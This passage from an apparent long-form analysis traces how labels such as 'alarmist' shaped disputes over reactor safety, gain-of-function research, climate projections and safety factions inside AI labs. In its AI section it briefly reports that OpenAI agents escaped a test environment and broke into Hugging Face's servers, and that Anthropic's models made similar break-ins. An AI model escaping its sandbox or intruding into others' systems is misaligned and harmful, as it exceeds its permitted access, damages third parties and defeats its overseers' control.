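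Insiders could also lose their standing. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, had spent his career developing reactors and remained a strong supporter of nuclear power. Weinberg recalled that Congressman Chet Holifield told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time for him to leave the field. The AEC removed him as director in 1973. His safety warnings were probably not the only reason, since he had also argued with the AEC about which type of reactor to develop.

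### Which reactor warnings held up

The final rules of December 1973 reflected Oak Ridge's warning about the fuel tubes. They lowered the tubes' temperature limit to 2,200°F, from 2,300°F in the interim rules. Both limits were far below the 2,700°F that manufacturers had considered safe.

Later tests gave less support to the fear that emergency water would not reach the core. From late 1978, researchers in Idaho tested a larger reactor with real nuclear fuel. The water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the official calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC let companies use more realistic calculations, because years of research had shown that the old ones overstated the danger. The critics had been right that the AEC did not know its safety margin, but the margin turned out to be larger than many of them had thought.

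In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency system started, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted. This refuted the confident view that such an accident was practically impossible, but it didn't confirm the critics' explanation of how one would happen, since the pumps worked until the operators intervened.

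A court had meanwhile upheld the interim rules. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that the court approved the AEC's refusal to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The judges had to decide only whether the agency had acted reasonably and followed its own regulations, so their ruling is not evidence that the plants were safe.

### The split of 1974 and the resignations of 1976

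In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave reactor licensing to the NRC and nuclear energy development to a separate agency. The regulator no longer had to promote the industry, but people continued to argue about who was fit to judge its risks.

In February 1976 three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and said publicly that reactors were too dangerous. They supported a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power in California and were involved with Creative Initiative, a spiritual movement that campaigned for the measure. This gave their opponents a non-engineering explanation for the resignations. The explanation may have been partly true, but it was not evidence about whether a particular reactor was safe.

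Bridenbaugh had worked on General Electric's Mark I containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. He worried that it was too weak to withstand the forces from a loss of cooling water. General Electric and the plants' owners did find that they had underestimated those forces, and the owners strengthened the structures in the following years. Containments of the same type failed at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami cut off the plant's power for days. People often describe that disaster as proof that Bridenbaugh was right. It supports the general worry about a small containment, but the forces that concerned him in 1976 did not cause the failure.

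Robert Pollard, a safety engineer at the NRC, resigned at about the same time over the Indian Point plant near New York City. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* quotes his description of the plant as "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, the chairman of the company that built it, replied that it had run for twelve years without harming the public. Luce did address the claim, but his answer was weak, because a plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year would still have about a 99% chance of getting through twelve years without one. Indian Point's last reactor closed in 2021 without the accident Pollard feared. That counts against the strongest reading of his warning, but it hardly helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

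Both sides lacked a trustworthy estimate of such probabilities. Hellström (1998), in *Science-Policy Interaction, Constitutive Policy Making and Risk*, reports that the AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for one in the 1960s. Brookhaven's scientists refused because they had too little data, and said that only "fringe members of the statistical community" would attempt it. Here the cautious side applied the label to people willing to give a number. The AEC later gave the job to Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor known to favour nuclear power. His 1975 study broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures and combined their probabilities. A later review led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but criticized the results, partly because Rasmussen's team had overlooked cases in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. Hellström notes that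 Brookhaven's refusal left it with little influence over how regulators came to measure risk.

### Sorting experiments at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that ordinary gut bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread a new disease. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the experiments.

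The participants agreed to sort experiments by estimated hazard, from minimal to high, and to require stronger precautions for the more hazardous ones, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They advised against some experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. A scientist could therefore support one experiment and oppose another without joining a side. The arguments were often heated, and some participants thought the exercise unnecessary, but they had a shared list of experiments to argue about.

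Estimates of the risk could also change. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss, who had been among the more worried scientists, led the effort to create a weakened strain. After studying how hard it was for the usual laboratory bacteria to survive or cause disease, he wrote an open letter in 1977 saying he no longer thought most of these experiments dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar proposals into official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later. Decades of such work have produced no known epidemic. The original fear was therefore largely mistaken, at least about ordinary experiments with weakened strains, though the precautions may have prevented some accidents.

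Asilomar had advantages that other disputes lack. The participants belonged to much the same profession, and nearly all wanted the research to continue. The meeting lacked opposing camps partly because of who had been invited. The organizers also left out biological weapons and most ethical questions, which would have been harder to grade. Critics outside the profession complained that scientists were making rules for themselves.

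### Rival statements in 2014

The dispute over making pathogens more dangerous became serious in 2011, when two laboratories reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work, often called gain-of-function research, would help scientists recognize dangerous viruses in nature. Opponents feared that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

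In July 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, scientists calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They wanted to curtail experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until someone had made a credible, quantitative comparison of the risks and benefits, and they suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely and that the work was essential.

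Both groups chose their own names, and neither name was an insult, but "Scientists for Science" suggests that the other side was against science, even though its members included prominent biologists and epidemiologists. Each group also asked people to sign its statement. Participants at Asilomar could say which experiments belonged in which grade, but in 2014 a biologist who approved of only some flu experiments could only sign one statement, both or neither.

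The most prominent estimates from the two sides differed enormously. Marc Lipsitch, a founder of the Cambridge group, and Thomas Inglesby began with the record of American high-security laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per year. They then put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%:

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% per laboratory-year

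0.2% × 60% = 0.12% per laboratory-year

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments and supported Scientists for Science, calculated that his laboratory's work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of the other two figures implies one pandemic every 10,000 years, which is more than three million times as often.

Most of that gap comes from two choices. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many laboratories, while Fouchier used his own, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. Fouchier also multiplied the effects of these precautions together, which is correct only if they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 500 chance of an infection each year, and three safeguards that each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that an infection gets past all three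 is 1 in 500 million per year. If a single mistake disables all three one time in 100, the chance is at least 1 in 50,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

Such a mistake happened in 2014, when American government scientists sent another laboratory what they thought was a mild flu virus, but the sample contained deadly H5N1. People who do not know that they are handling a dangerous virus will not follow the plan for one. Lewis's review found the same problem in Rasmussen's reactor study, and it does not depend on which camp an analyst belongs to. However, Lipsitch and Inglesby had data on only four infections, none of them with an altered flu virus, and their range of 5% to 60% came from models of how such a virus might spread.

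Fouchier had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and the Cambridge group was publicly committed to the view that the risk was serious. Either could have influenced the choice of assumptions. But the assumptions alone are enough to explain the gap, so its size is not evidence of distortion. Despite the gap, Lipsitch, Fouchier and others published a joint article in 2015 that set out their disagreements.

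### Policy from 2014 to 2026

In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It commissioned a risk analysis from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. Gryphon mostly compared the risks of different experiments and avoided giving an overall probability of a pandemic, because it had too little data on human error in laboratories. Brookhaven had given a similar reason for its refusal, but Gryphon's comparisons at least showed officials which experiments to worry about.

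The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. After 2020, the dispute over whether the COVID-19 virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan turned "gain-of-function" into a political accusation in the United States. A biologist's view of a particular experiment could now look like a view about China or about the officials who had funded research there.

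In May 2025, the day before a broader review policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. They missed the September deadline, and over the following months scientists and the NIH argued about which projects the order covered. Participants at Asilomar had also had to decide which experiments were dangerous, but by 2025 the label "gain-of-function" had become a reason to take sides.

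### Why no case isolates the label

Each dispute had other causes that could have produced the same result. Oppenheimer had powerful enemies and a damaging security file. The AEC had licences to issue, and flu researchers had grants to protect. Each dispute also involved questions that nobody could answer at the time. The cases show that people used labels and claims about motives to discredit critics, but they don't show how much this changed anyone's estimate of a risk.

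The famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about critics who were treated unjustly or who later seemed to have been right, and seldom about the engineer who warned of a danger, became known as an alarmist and was wrong. A list of famous cases will therefore make labelled critics look more reliable than they were.

The cooling hearings offer the closest thing to a fair comparison. Outside critics and Oak Ridge researchers raised similar doubts, and the AEC found the researchers harder to dismiss. But the researchers had also run the experiments, so a commissioner who gave their doubts more weight might have been responding either to their lack of a label or to their evidence of brittle tubes.

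## How climate scientists moderated their claims to avoid being called alarmist

A scientist who has watched a colleague lose standing over a warning may keep quiet or give the same warning in a milder form. It is hard to notice when scientists soften their warnings to avoid a label, because they all still give estimates. Suppose five scientists privately expect the sea to rise by 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 cm this century, an average of 60 cm. If the two with the highest estimates both write 60 cm to avoid sounding alarmist, the average falls to 54 cm. The top of the range falls from 80 cm to 60 cm, which matters more to an engineer planning a sea wall.

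Label avoidance works against the shift toward extremes that group discussion can produce. A group of worried scientists might talk one another into higher private estimates and then publish lower ones, so both influences may be present even when the published figure is moderate. Label avoidance also conflicts with self-categorization theory's prediction that a group will move away from its rival, because the group responds to the rival's accusation by moving its public statements toward the rival's position.

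Climate science is a good case for studying this because opponents have called its researchers alarmist for decades, and some of the researchers' predictions are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Who used which label

*Moderation impossible?* (Nerlich, 2013) traces newspaper use of "alarmist" about climate change back to 1980. The word appeared in a headline in 1989, when the climatologist James Hansen wrote an article called "I'm not being an alarmist about the greenhouse effect" in response to Patrick Michaels, another climatologist, who had written about a "climate of fear". Michaels accepted that the greenhouse effect existed but thought it beneficial. He wrote of "us 'contrarians'", adopting a word that Senator Al Gore had used as a criticism.

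Making Science Public's *Climate alarmism and climate realism* (2017) counts later uses of "alarmist" and "alarmism" in the news. They peaked when mainstream climate science was getting publicity, for example around Gore's 2006 film, the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the 2009 Copenhagen summit. The IPCC is the United Nations body that summarizes climate research. Its authors were therefore especially likely to be called alarmist around the time they published a major report.

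*Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* (Jaspal, Nerlich and van Vuuren, 2015) examined 50 newspaper articles from 1990, 1997 and 2006, over which time the use of "sceptic" changed. In 1990, journalists applied "greenhouse sceptic" to other people. By 1997, some critics of climate science proudly used the term for themselves. In 2006, a geologist objected that real sceptics ask for evidence, and preferred to call the critics "contrarians". The same year, a columnist complained that the newer word "denier" equated sceptics with people who deny the Holocaust.

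Scientists later organized a petition asking the media to stop using "climate skeptic". The New York Times reported that Mark Boslough, the physicist who started it, thought the phrase was wrong because the people it described did not embrace the scientific method. In 2015 the Associated Press told its journalists to avoid both "skeptic" and "denier", according to Northward Ho's blog post *I have no doubt AP got this wrong* (2015), which welcomed dropping "skeptic" but opposed dropping "denier".

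The labels "denier" and "alarmist" each lumped together people with different opinions. Cook (2020), in *Deconstructing Climate Science Denial*, cites a distinction between doubting that the planet is warming, doubting that humans are the cause, and doubting that the effects will be serious. Other people doubt none of these things but oppose a particular policy. Breakthrough Institute's *Questioning the Wisdom of Denier Discourse* describes how Joe Nocera, a columnist who considered climate change a serious threat, was listed among the "climate ignorati" after supporting an oil pipeline. "Alarmist" could likewise mean a scientist with a high estimate, a campaigner for drastic policies, or anyone who accepted the mainstream view.

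A "lukewarmer" accepts human-caused warming but expects little harm from it, a position between the two camps. Howarth and Sharman, whose review *Labeling opinions in the climate debate* criticizes the labels used in the debate, wrote in The Conversation that even this term sits toward the sceptical end. They found no label for the many people who take no part in the debate. They also argue that labels fix opinions in place, because people stop listening to opponents they have labelled and so never learn that those opponents have changed their minds.

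### The dispute over two groups of researchers

In 2010 William Anderegg and three colleagues sorted 1,372 climate researchers into those convinced and those unconvinced by the evidence that humans are changing the climate. Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reports that 97–98% of the most actively publishing researchers accepted the IPCC's main conclusions. Saffron O'Neill and Max Boykoff, who study climate communication, objected that Anderegg's paper listed "climate denier" among its key terms and used "skeptic", "contrarian" and "denier" indiscriminately. They predicted that continuing to do so would polarize opinion further.

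In *Reply to O’Neill and Boykoff*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered that they had used the words "sceptic", "denier" and "contrarian" only to place their study in context. In their methods and results, they had used only the terms "convinced" and "unconvinced", and they had sorted people by public statements without guessing at motives. They agreed that the unconvinced might include all three types, which their method could not distinguish. According to a defence of the study on RealClimate, a climate science blog, only three of the 1,372 researchers fell into both groups, two of them because they had signed a statement they did not support.

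The reply answers the criticism that the labels affected the results. But researchers with mixed opinions may sign neither side's statement and so not be counted, which means the small overlap does not show that researchers hold only two positions. Public statements also cannot show what a researcher has toned down.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, climate scientists accused of alarmism are more likely to understate risks than to exaggerate them.

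In 2001 the IPCC predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 mm per year on average, but measurements for 1993 to 2006 showed a rise of 3.3 mm per year.

The IPCC's 2007 report is a more revealing case because Brysse and colleagues could reconstruct the choice its authors faced. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than computer models had predicted. The authors could have used the models anyway with a warning, presented several rough estimates, or described their figure as a probable minimum. Instead, they assumed that ice flow would stay roughly constant over the century and did not try to forecast any acceleration. They projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and noted what this range left out. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres. In 2021 the IPCC's own range was 0.28 to 1.01 metres, depending on emissions.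 The 2007 figures now look low, although the 2021 report was also based on better evidence.

Several of the 2007 authors told the researchers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information they had, which may be true. Even so, a reader who skipped the note would have thought the danger was smaller than many specialists feared.

Brysse and colleagues also describe a case in which NASA was criticized for a dramatic warning. In February 1992, the agency announced that a severe ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its aircraft had measured high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. An editorial in the *Washington Times* called the announcement "the cry of the apocalyptic". A NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". This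 is fairly direct evidence that an accusation of alarmism changed when an organization issued warnings, although as far as anyone knows it did not change the estimates themselves. An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in the winter of 2010–11.

In a 2009 interview, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those the IPCC had published. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said in another interview that he thought each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He thought this was partly because industry attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made others more careful. These are two people's impressions of what their colleagues privately believed, and nobody has the private figures.

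### Whether fear of the label explains the caution

If climate scientists were lowering their estimates to avoid being called alarmist, their temperature projections should be too low, because opponents have attacked these for as long as any part of climate science. But the projections mostly are not too low. Brysse and colleagues cite an analysis in which the IPCC's first report predicted too much warming and the next three, taken together, were in line with observations. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the emissions and other influences that modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

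The large underestimates concerned ice and the sea, where the models were weakest, which fits a shortage of knowledge better than fear of being called alarmist. Fear may still have played a part. Other scientists can inspect the model behind a temperature projection, but the 2007 authors had to decide as a committee how to account for the ice, and a committee has more room to settle on the less alarming choice.

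Brysse and colleagues attribute the caution more to the value scientists place on restraint than to fear of being called alarmist. Scientists' statistical conventions reflect this restraint, since they usually protect more strictly against false positives than against missed effects. The caution appears among scientists from many countries, including places where they faced little political pressure, and it began before some of the worst attacks. Brysse and colleagues also find it in a dispute with no political stakes. In the 1980s, some geologists resisted the proposal that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic.

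If restraint is the cause, most of the underestimation comes from a professional habit that would exist without any factions, and only the remainder comes from scientists trying to avoid being called alarmist. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a scientist who has learned to distrust drama has colleagues who have learned the same, and may fear their opinion more than a newspaper's.

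The size of the underestimation is uncertain too. Brysse and colleagues admit that they examined a small share of all climate projections. Cook repeats the claim that IPCC predictions are 20 times more likely to underestimate climate impacts than to overestimate them, but that ratio comes from a study of media coverage of new scientific findings. Editors may prefer findings that are worse than expected, so the ratio is a poor measure of the IPCC's errors.

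### The "pause" in global warming

Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues made a different argument in 2015. They proposed that opponents' ideas had entered scientists' own language and thinking without the scientists intending it, which they called seepage. In a summary, Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Seepage*, Lewandowsky describes three ways this could happen:

- In stereotype threat, people react to an unflattering stereotype of their group, so scientists whom others call alarmists may play down a danger.
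- In pluralistic ignorance, members of a majority wrongly think they are in the minority, because the other side gets so much attention.
- In the third-person effect, people believe that persuasion works on others more than on themselves, and so fail to guard against it.

Only stereotype threat depends on the label.

Lewandowsky and colleagues use the "pause" as their example. For about a decade after 1998, an exceptionally hot year, surface temperatures rose more slowly than before. Opponents announced that global warming had stopped. Scientists disagreed, but they published more than 200 papers on the slowdown, and many adopted the words "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that scientists had made no such effort to explain an equally long period of unusually fast warming up to 2007.

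Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, disputed this, and Lewandowsky answered him in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World. Betts pointed out that governments had begun to want forecasts for the next decade, which gave scientists a good reason to study short-term changes. He also thought the fast warming after 1992 needed little explanation, because the cooling effect of a volcanic eruption was wearing off. Lewandowsky replied that the eruption could not account for all the 15-year periods in question. He also quoted papers that had presented the slowdown as a puzzle for the theory of greenhouse warming, which earlier climatologists would not have done.

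Lewandowsky seems right about the wording of those papers. But he agrees that all the research on the "pause" concluded that warming was continuing. If seepage occurred, it affected scientists' choice of topics and how they introduced their work much more than their findings. Answering a question that the public keeps asking is also an ordinary part of a scientist's job.

A sceptical reply, Climate Etc.'s *A key admission regarding climate memes* (2015), accepted that scientists would try not to seem alarmist, but only "to a very modest degree", since it considered alarmism common among people who accepted the consensus. In 2019 Lewandowsky and colleagues called their own earlier evidence circumstantial. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) therefore used a simulation. Its 1,000 agents began by assigning a 1% probability to human-caused climate change and updated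 it every year using real temperature records from 1950 to 2017. Adding a minority that looked at only a few years of data at a time and interpreted them with a bias delayed agreement but did not prevent it. This shows how stubborn participants can slow a discussion, but the agents had no reputations to protect, so the simulation provides no evidence about label avoidance.

### What scientists report about themselves

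Some scientists report holding back. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, said in response to the seepage paper that attacks on his public statements probably cause him "to water down what I say". The simulation paper cites a 2018 study by Ley, who interviewed scientists whose emails opponents had requested under freedom-of-information laws. All of them had changed how they communicated. Many censored themselves, others switched to the telephone, and a minority felt less able to express research ideas.

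Climate scientists who fear being called alarmist are often worried about what their colleagues will think. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, interviewed 47 climate experts in the United States and Britain in 2018, most of them natural scientists, about taking public positions on policy. Interviewees worried that even a suspicion of bias could damage a career, and they most feared suspicion from other scientists, who judge their research. Some felt the opposite pressure, a duty to sound the alarm. According to Slashdot's *Climate scientists respond to attacks on objectivity*, researchers who had expressed strong fears about the climate in a 2024 *Guardian* survey said that some fellow scientists had ridiculed them and accused them of spreading doom.

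The clearest figures come from outside climate science. In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed 82 researchers whose NIH grants critics had attacked as a waste of public money. None lost funding, but about half said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and a quarter had dropped whole topics. These critics had not accused the researchers of alarmism, and those who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond to the survey. Still, the results suggest that an attack can change what scientists study even when they keep their funding.

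None of these studies compared scientists' public and private estimates, for example by letting a random half of a group of IPCC authors answer anonymously. The interviews therefore show that some scientists hold back, but not how many centimetres this takes off their public estimates.

### Accurate labels and false balance

Some labels may be accurate, and avoiding those has a drawback. Cook argues that "denial" correctly describes rejecting well-established evidence by, for example, selecting a few convenient years of data. He also shows that dissent can look larger than it is, citing a petition against the consensus with more than 31,000 signatures, over 99% of them from people with no research expertise in climate science. A broadcaster who invites one scientist from each side also gives viewers the impression of an even split, although Anderegg found a split of about 97 to 3 among active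 researchers. Neutral names for the two sides could strengthen that impression.

Journalists can avoid false balance without labeling people. They can report that a claim contradicts the temperature record and that nearly all active researchers reject it. The audience learns more from this than from the word "denier", and the speaker can drop the claim without changing sides.

The label "alarmist" should also be judged by its accuracy. In *The new climate discourse*, Risbey (2008) examined whether words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" fitted the evidence on climate change. According to Brysse and colleagues, he found their use reasonable. He later coauthored the seepage paper, so he was not neutral, but he compared the words with the science instead of asking who had used them.

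Defending a label as accurate works better when the evidence is overwhelming, as it is for human-caused warming. That defence is weak in disputes over how far the sea will rise by 2100, because informed scientists have given estimates from about 0.2 to 2 metres.

Howarth and Sharman think that removing labels could make the debate more constructive, but they cite no experiment that tested this. O'Neill and Boykoff's warning that the words would polarize opinion was also a prediction. Experiments that hide party names, like the climate forecasting study, remove a different cue. A direct test would compare readers' risk estimates after the same article with and without the words "alarmist" and "denier". The Associated Press's decision is a poor substitute for such a test, because other news organizations kept the words and American climate politics changed in many other ways over the following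 years.

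## Safety and speed factions inside AI labs

At the companies that build the most advanced AI, people in the safety and speed factions have shared an employer, whereas climate scientists mostly heard the word "alarmist" from people outside their profession. Some members of these factions have left to found or join a rival company. Almost everything the public knows about the factions comes from leaks, resignation posts and statements by people with something to gain or lose, so the record is weaker than the one historians have for Challenger or the AEC.

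### OpenAI's "tribes" and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft in 2019. That year its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the company's factions "tribes" in an email to staff, as Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes three of them, devoted to exploratory research, to safety and to working like a start-up. The email is good evidence that people inside the company saw divisions years before most outsiders did, but not that the groups estimated the danger differently. Nobody has published any estimates from that time. Later accounts that describe only two sides leave out one of the three groups.

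In late 2020 several senior staff left OpenAI, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, gives the usual explanation that the seven founders thought OpenAI's leaders were neglecting safety to win market share. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different account to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. He denied that the group had left because it disliked commercial products, and pointed out that he had helped build GPT-3 and bring it to market. He said they had disagreed about how to develop and sell AI models, and that it made little sense to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

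Founders usually give flattering accounts of why they left, but the work on GPT-3 is documented. The members of the supposed safety faction had built that model, OpenAI's most powerful at the time, so a label that contrasts safety with speed never described them well.

### How outsiders explained the board crisis

Most labels now common in AI are newer than these factions. Internet users had called people who expected social collapse "doomers" since the 2000s, and by 2023 many used the word for people worried about AI. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". The movement's supporters called their opponents "decels".

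On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within five days. The Economist explained the crisis as a sign of a wider split between "doomers" and "boomers", and Hao and Warzel described a struggle between two ideological extremes.

OpenAI employees' reactions to Sam Altman's dismissal fit poorly with the explanation that it was a fight between doomers and accelerationists. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems with Sutskever, also called on the board to resign. Under that explanation, both men would count as prominent doomers, yet they sided against the board. The letter is also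 an unreliable measure of employees' opinions on risk, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt.

Those involved also gave other reasons. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the removal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, although OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things. Safety was therefore one of the subjects on which directors thought they could not get reliable information. A director could object to being misinformed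 about safety whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

### The departures of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic.

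Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month before them, told Fortune that the number of staff working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August. That is one former employee's count, and some of the staff may have left for ordinary reasons. But as in the example of the 15 worried staff, a loss on that scale would lower the company's average estimate of the danger even if nobody changed their mind.

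Money also affected what the public heard. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Before that, a former employee might have stayed silent because they were content, feared being labeled or wanted to keep their shares.

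### A resignation at Anthropic

Arguments about safety became much more public in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models about a week later.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's argument. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He believed researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

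Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general ability. A colleague who guessed his views from his job would probably have assumed he favored speed. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which limits how much he could have seen there. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives three years, but that was his total time at both companies. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that his concern was about the future.

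Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him in posts that VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing advanced models, wrote that the more senior employees were generally more concerned.

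Coxon and Hubinger seem to have much the same view of the danger but disagree about what to do. One left the industry, while the other kept working at the company. Calling both of them "doomers" would obscure this disagreement, the one difference that affected their behaviour.

Anthropic answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Fortune notes that sceptics suspect AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt and told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticized both companies, so it is hard to see how he stood to profit.

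### Influential researchers and three dismissals

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenged executives at OpenAI and elsewhere. Very few people can do their work, and the most sought-after had received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so their employers could not easily ignore them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers.

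OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's policies to what it was seeing in its technology and how fast capabilities were advancing. Both explanations could be right. Curi relied partly on unnamed sources, and researchers who talk to a journalist about their influence may overrate it. Executives had other reasons to change course, including public anger after the summer's incidents.

If Curi is right, these researchers differ from the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, most of whom kept quiet because they feared being labeled or feared their boss. But the researchers who speak freely are the ones a company most needs to keep, and a junior engineer with the same worry may still say nothing.

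On 1 October it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

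Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

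An outsider can't decide between these accounts without knowing what information the three shared and what the rules were. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people who annoy it. Oppenheimer's case was ambiguous in the same way, although the AEC published its charges and evidence.

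The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree. This could happen even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, as with Morrison and Milliken's dissenter who missed a promotion. No published study has measured whether it did happen.

### A statement by former opponents

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the statement's signers included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists. Verdon's name appeared near those of Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both organizations campaign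 about catastrophic risk. Leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the organizers counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

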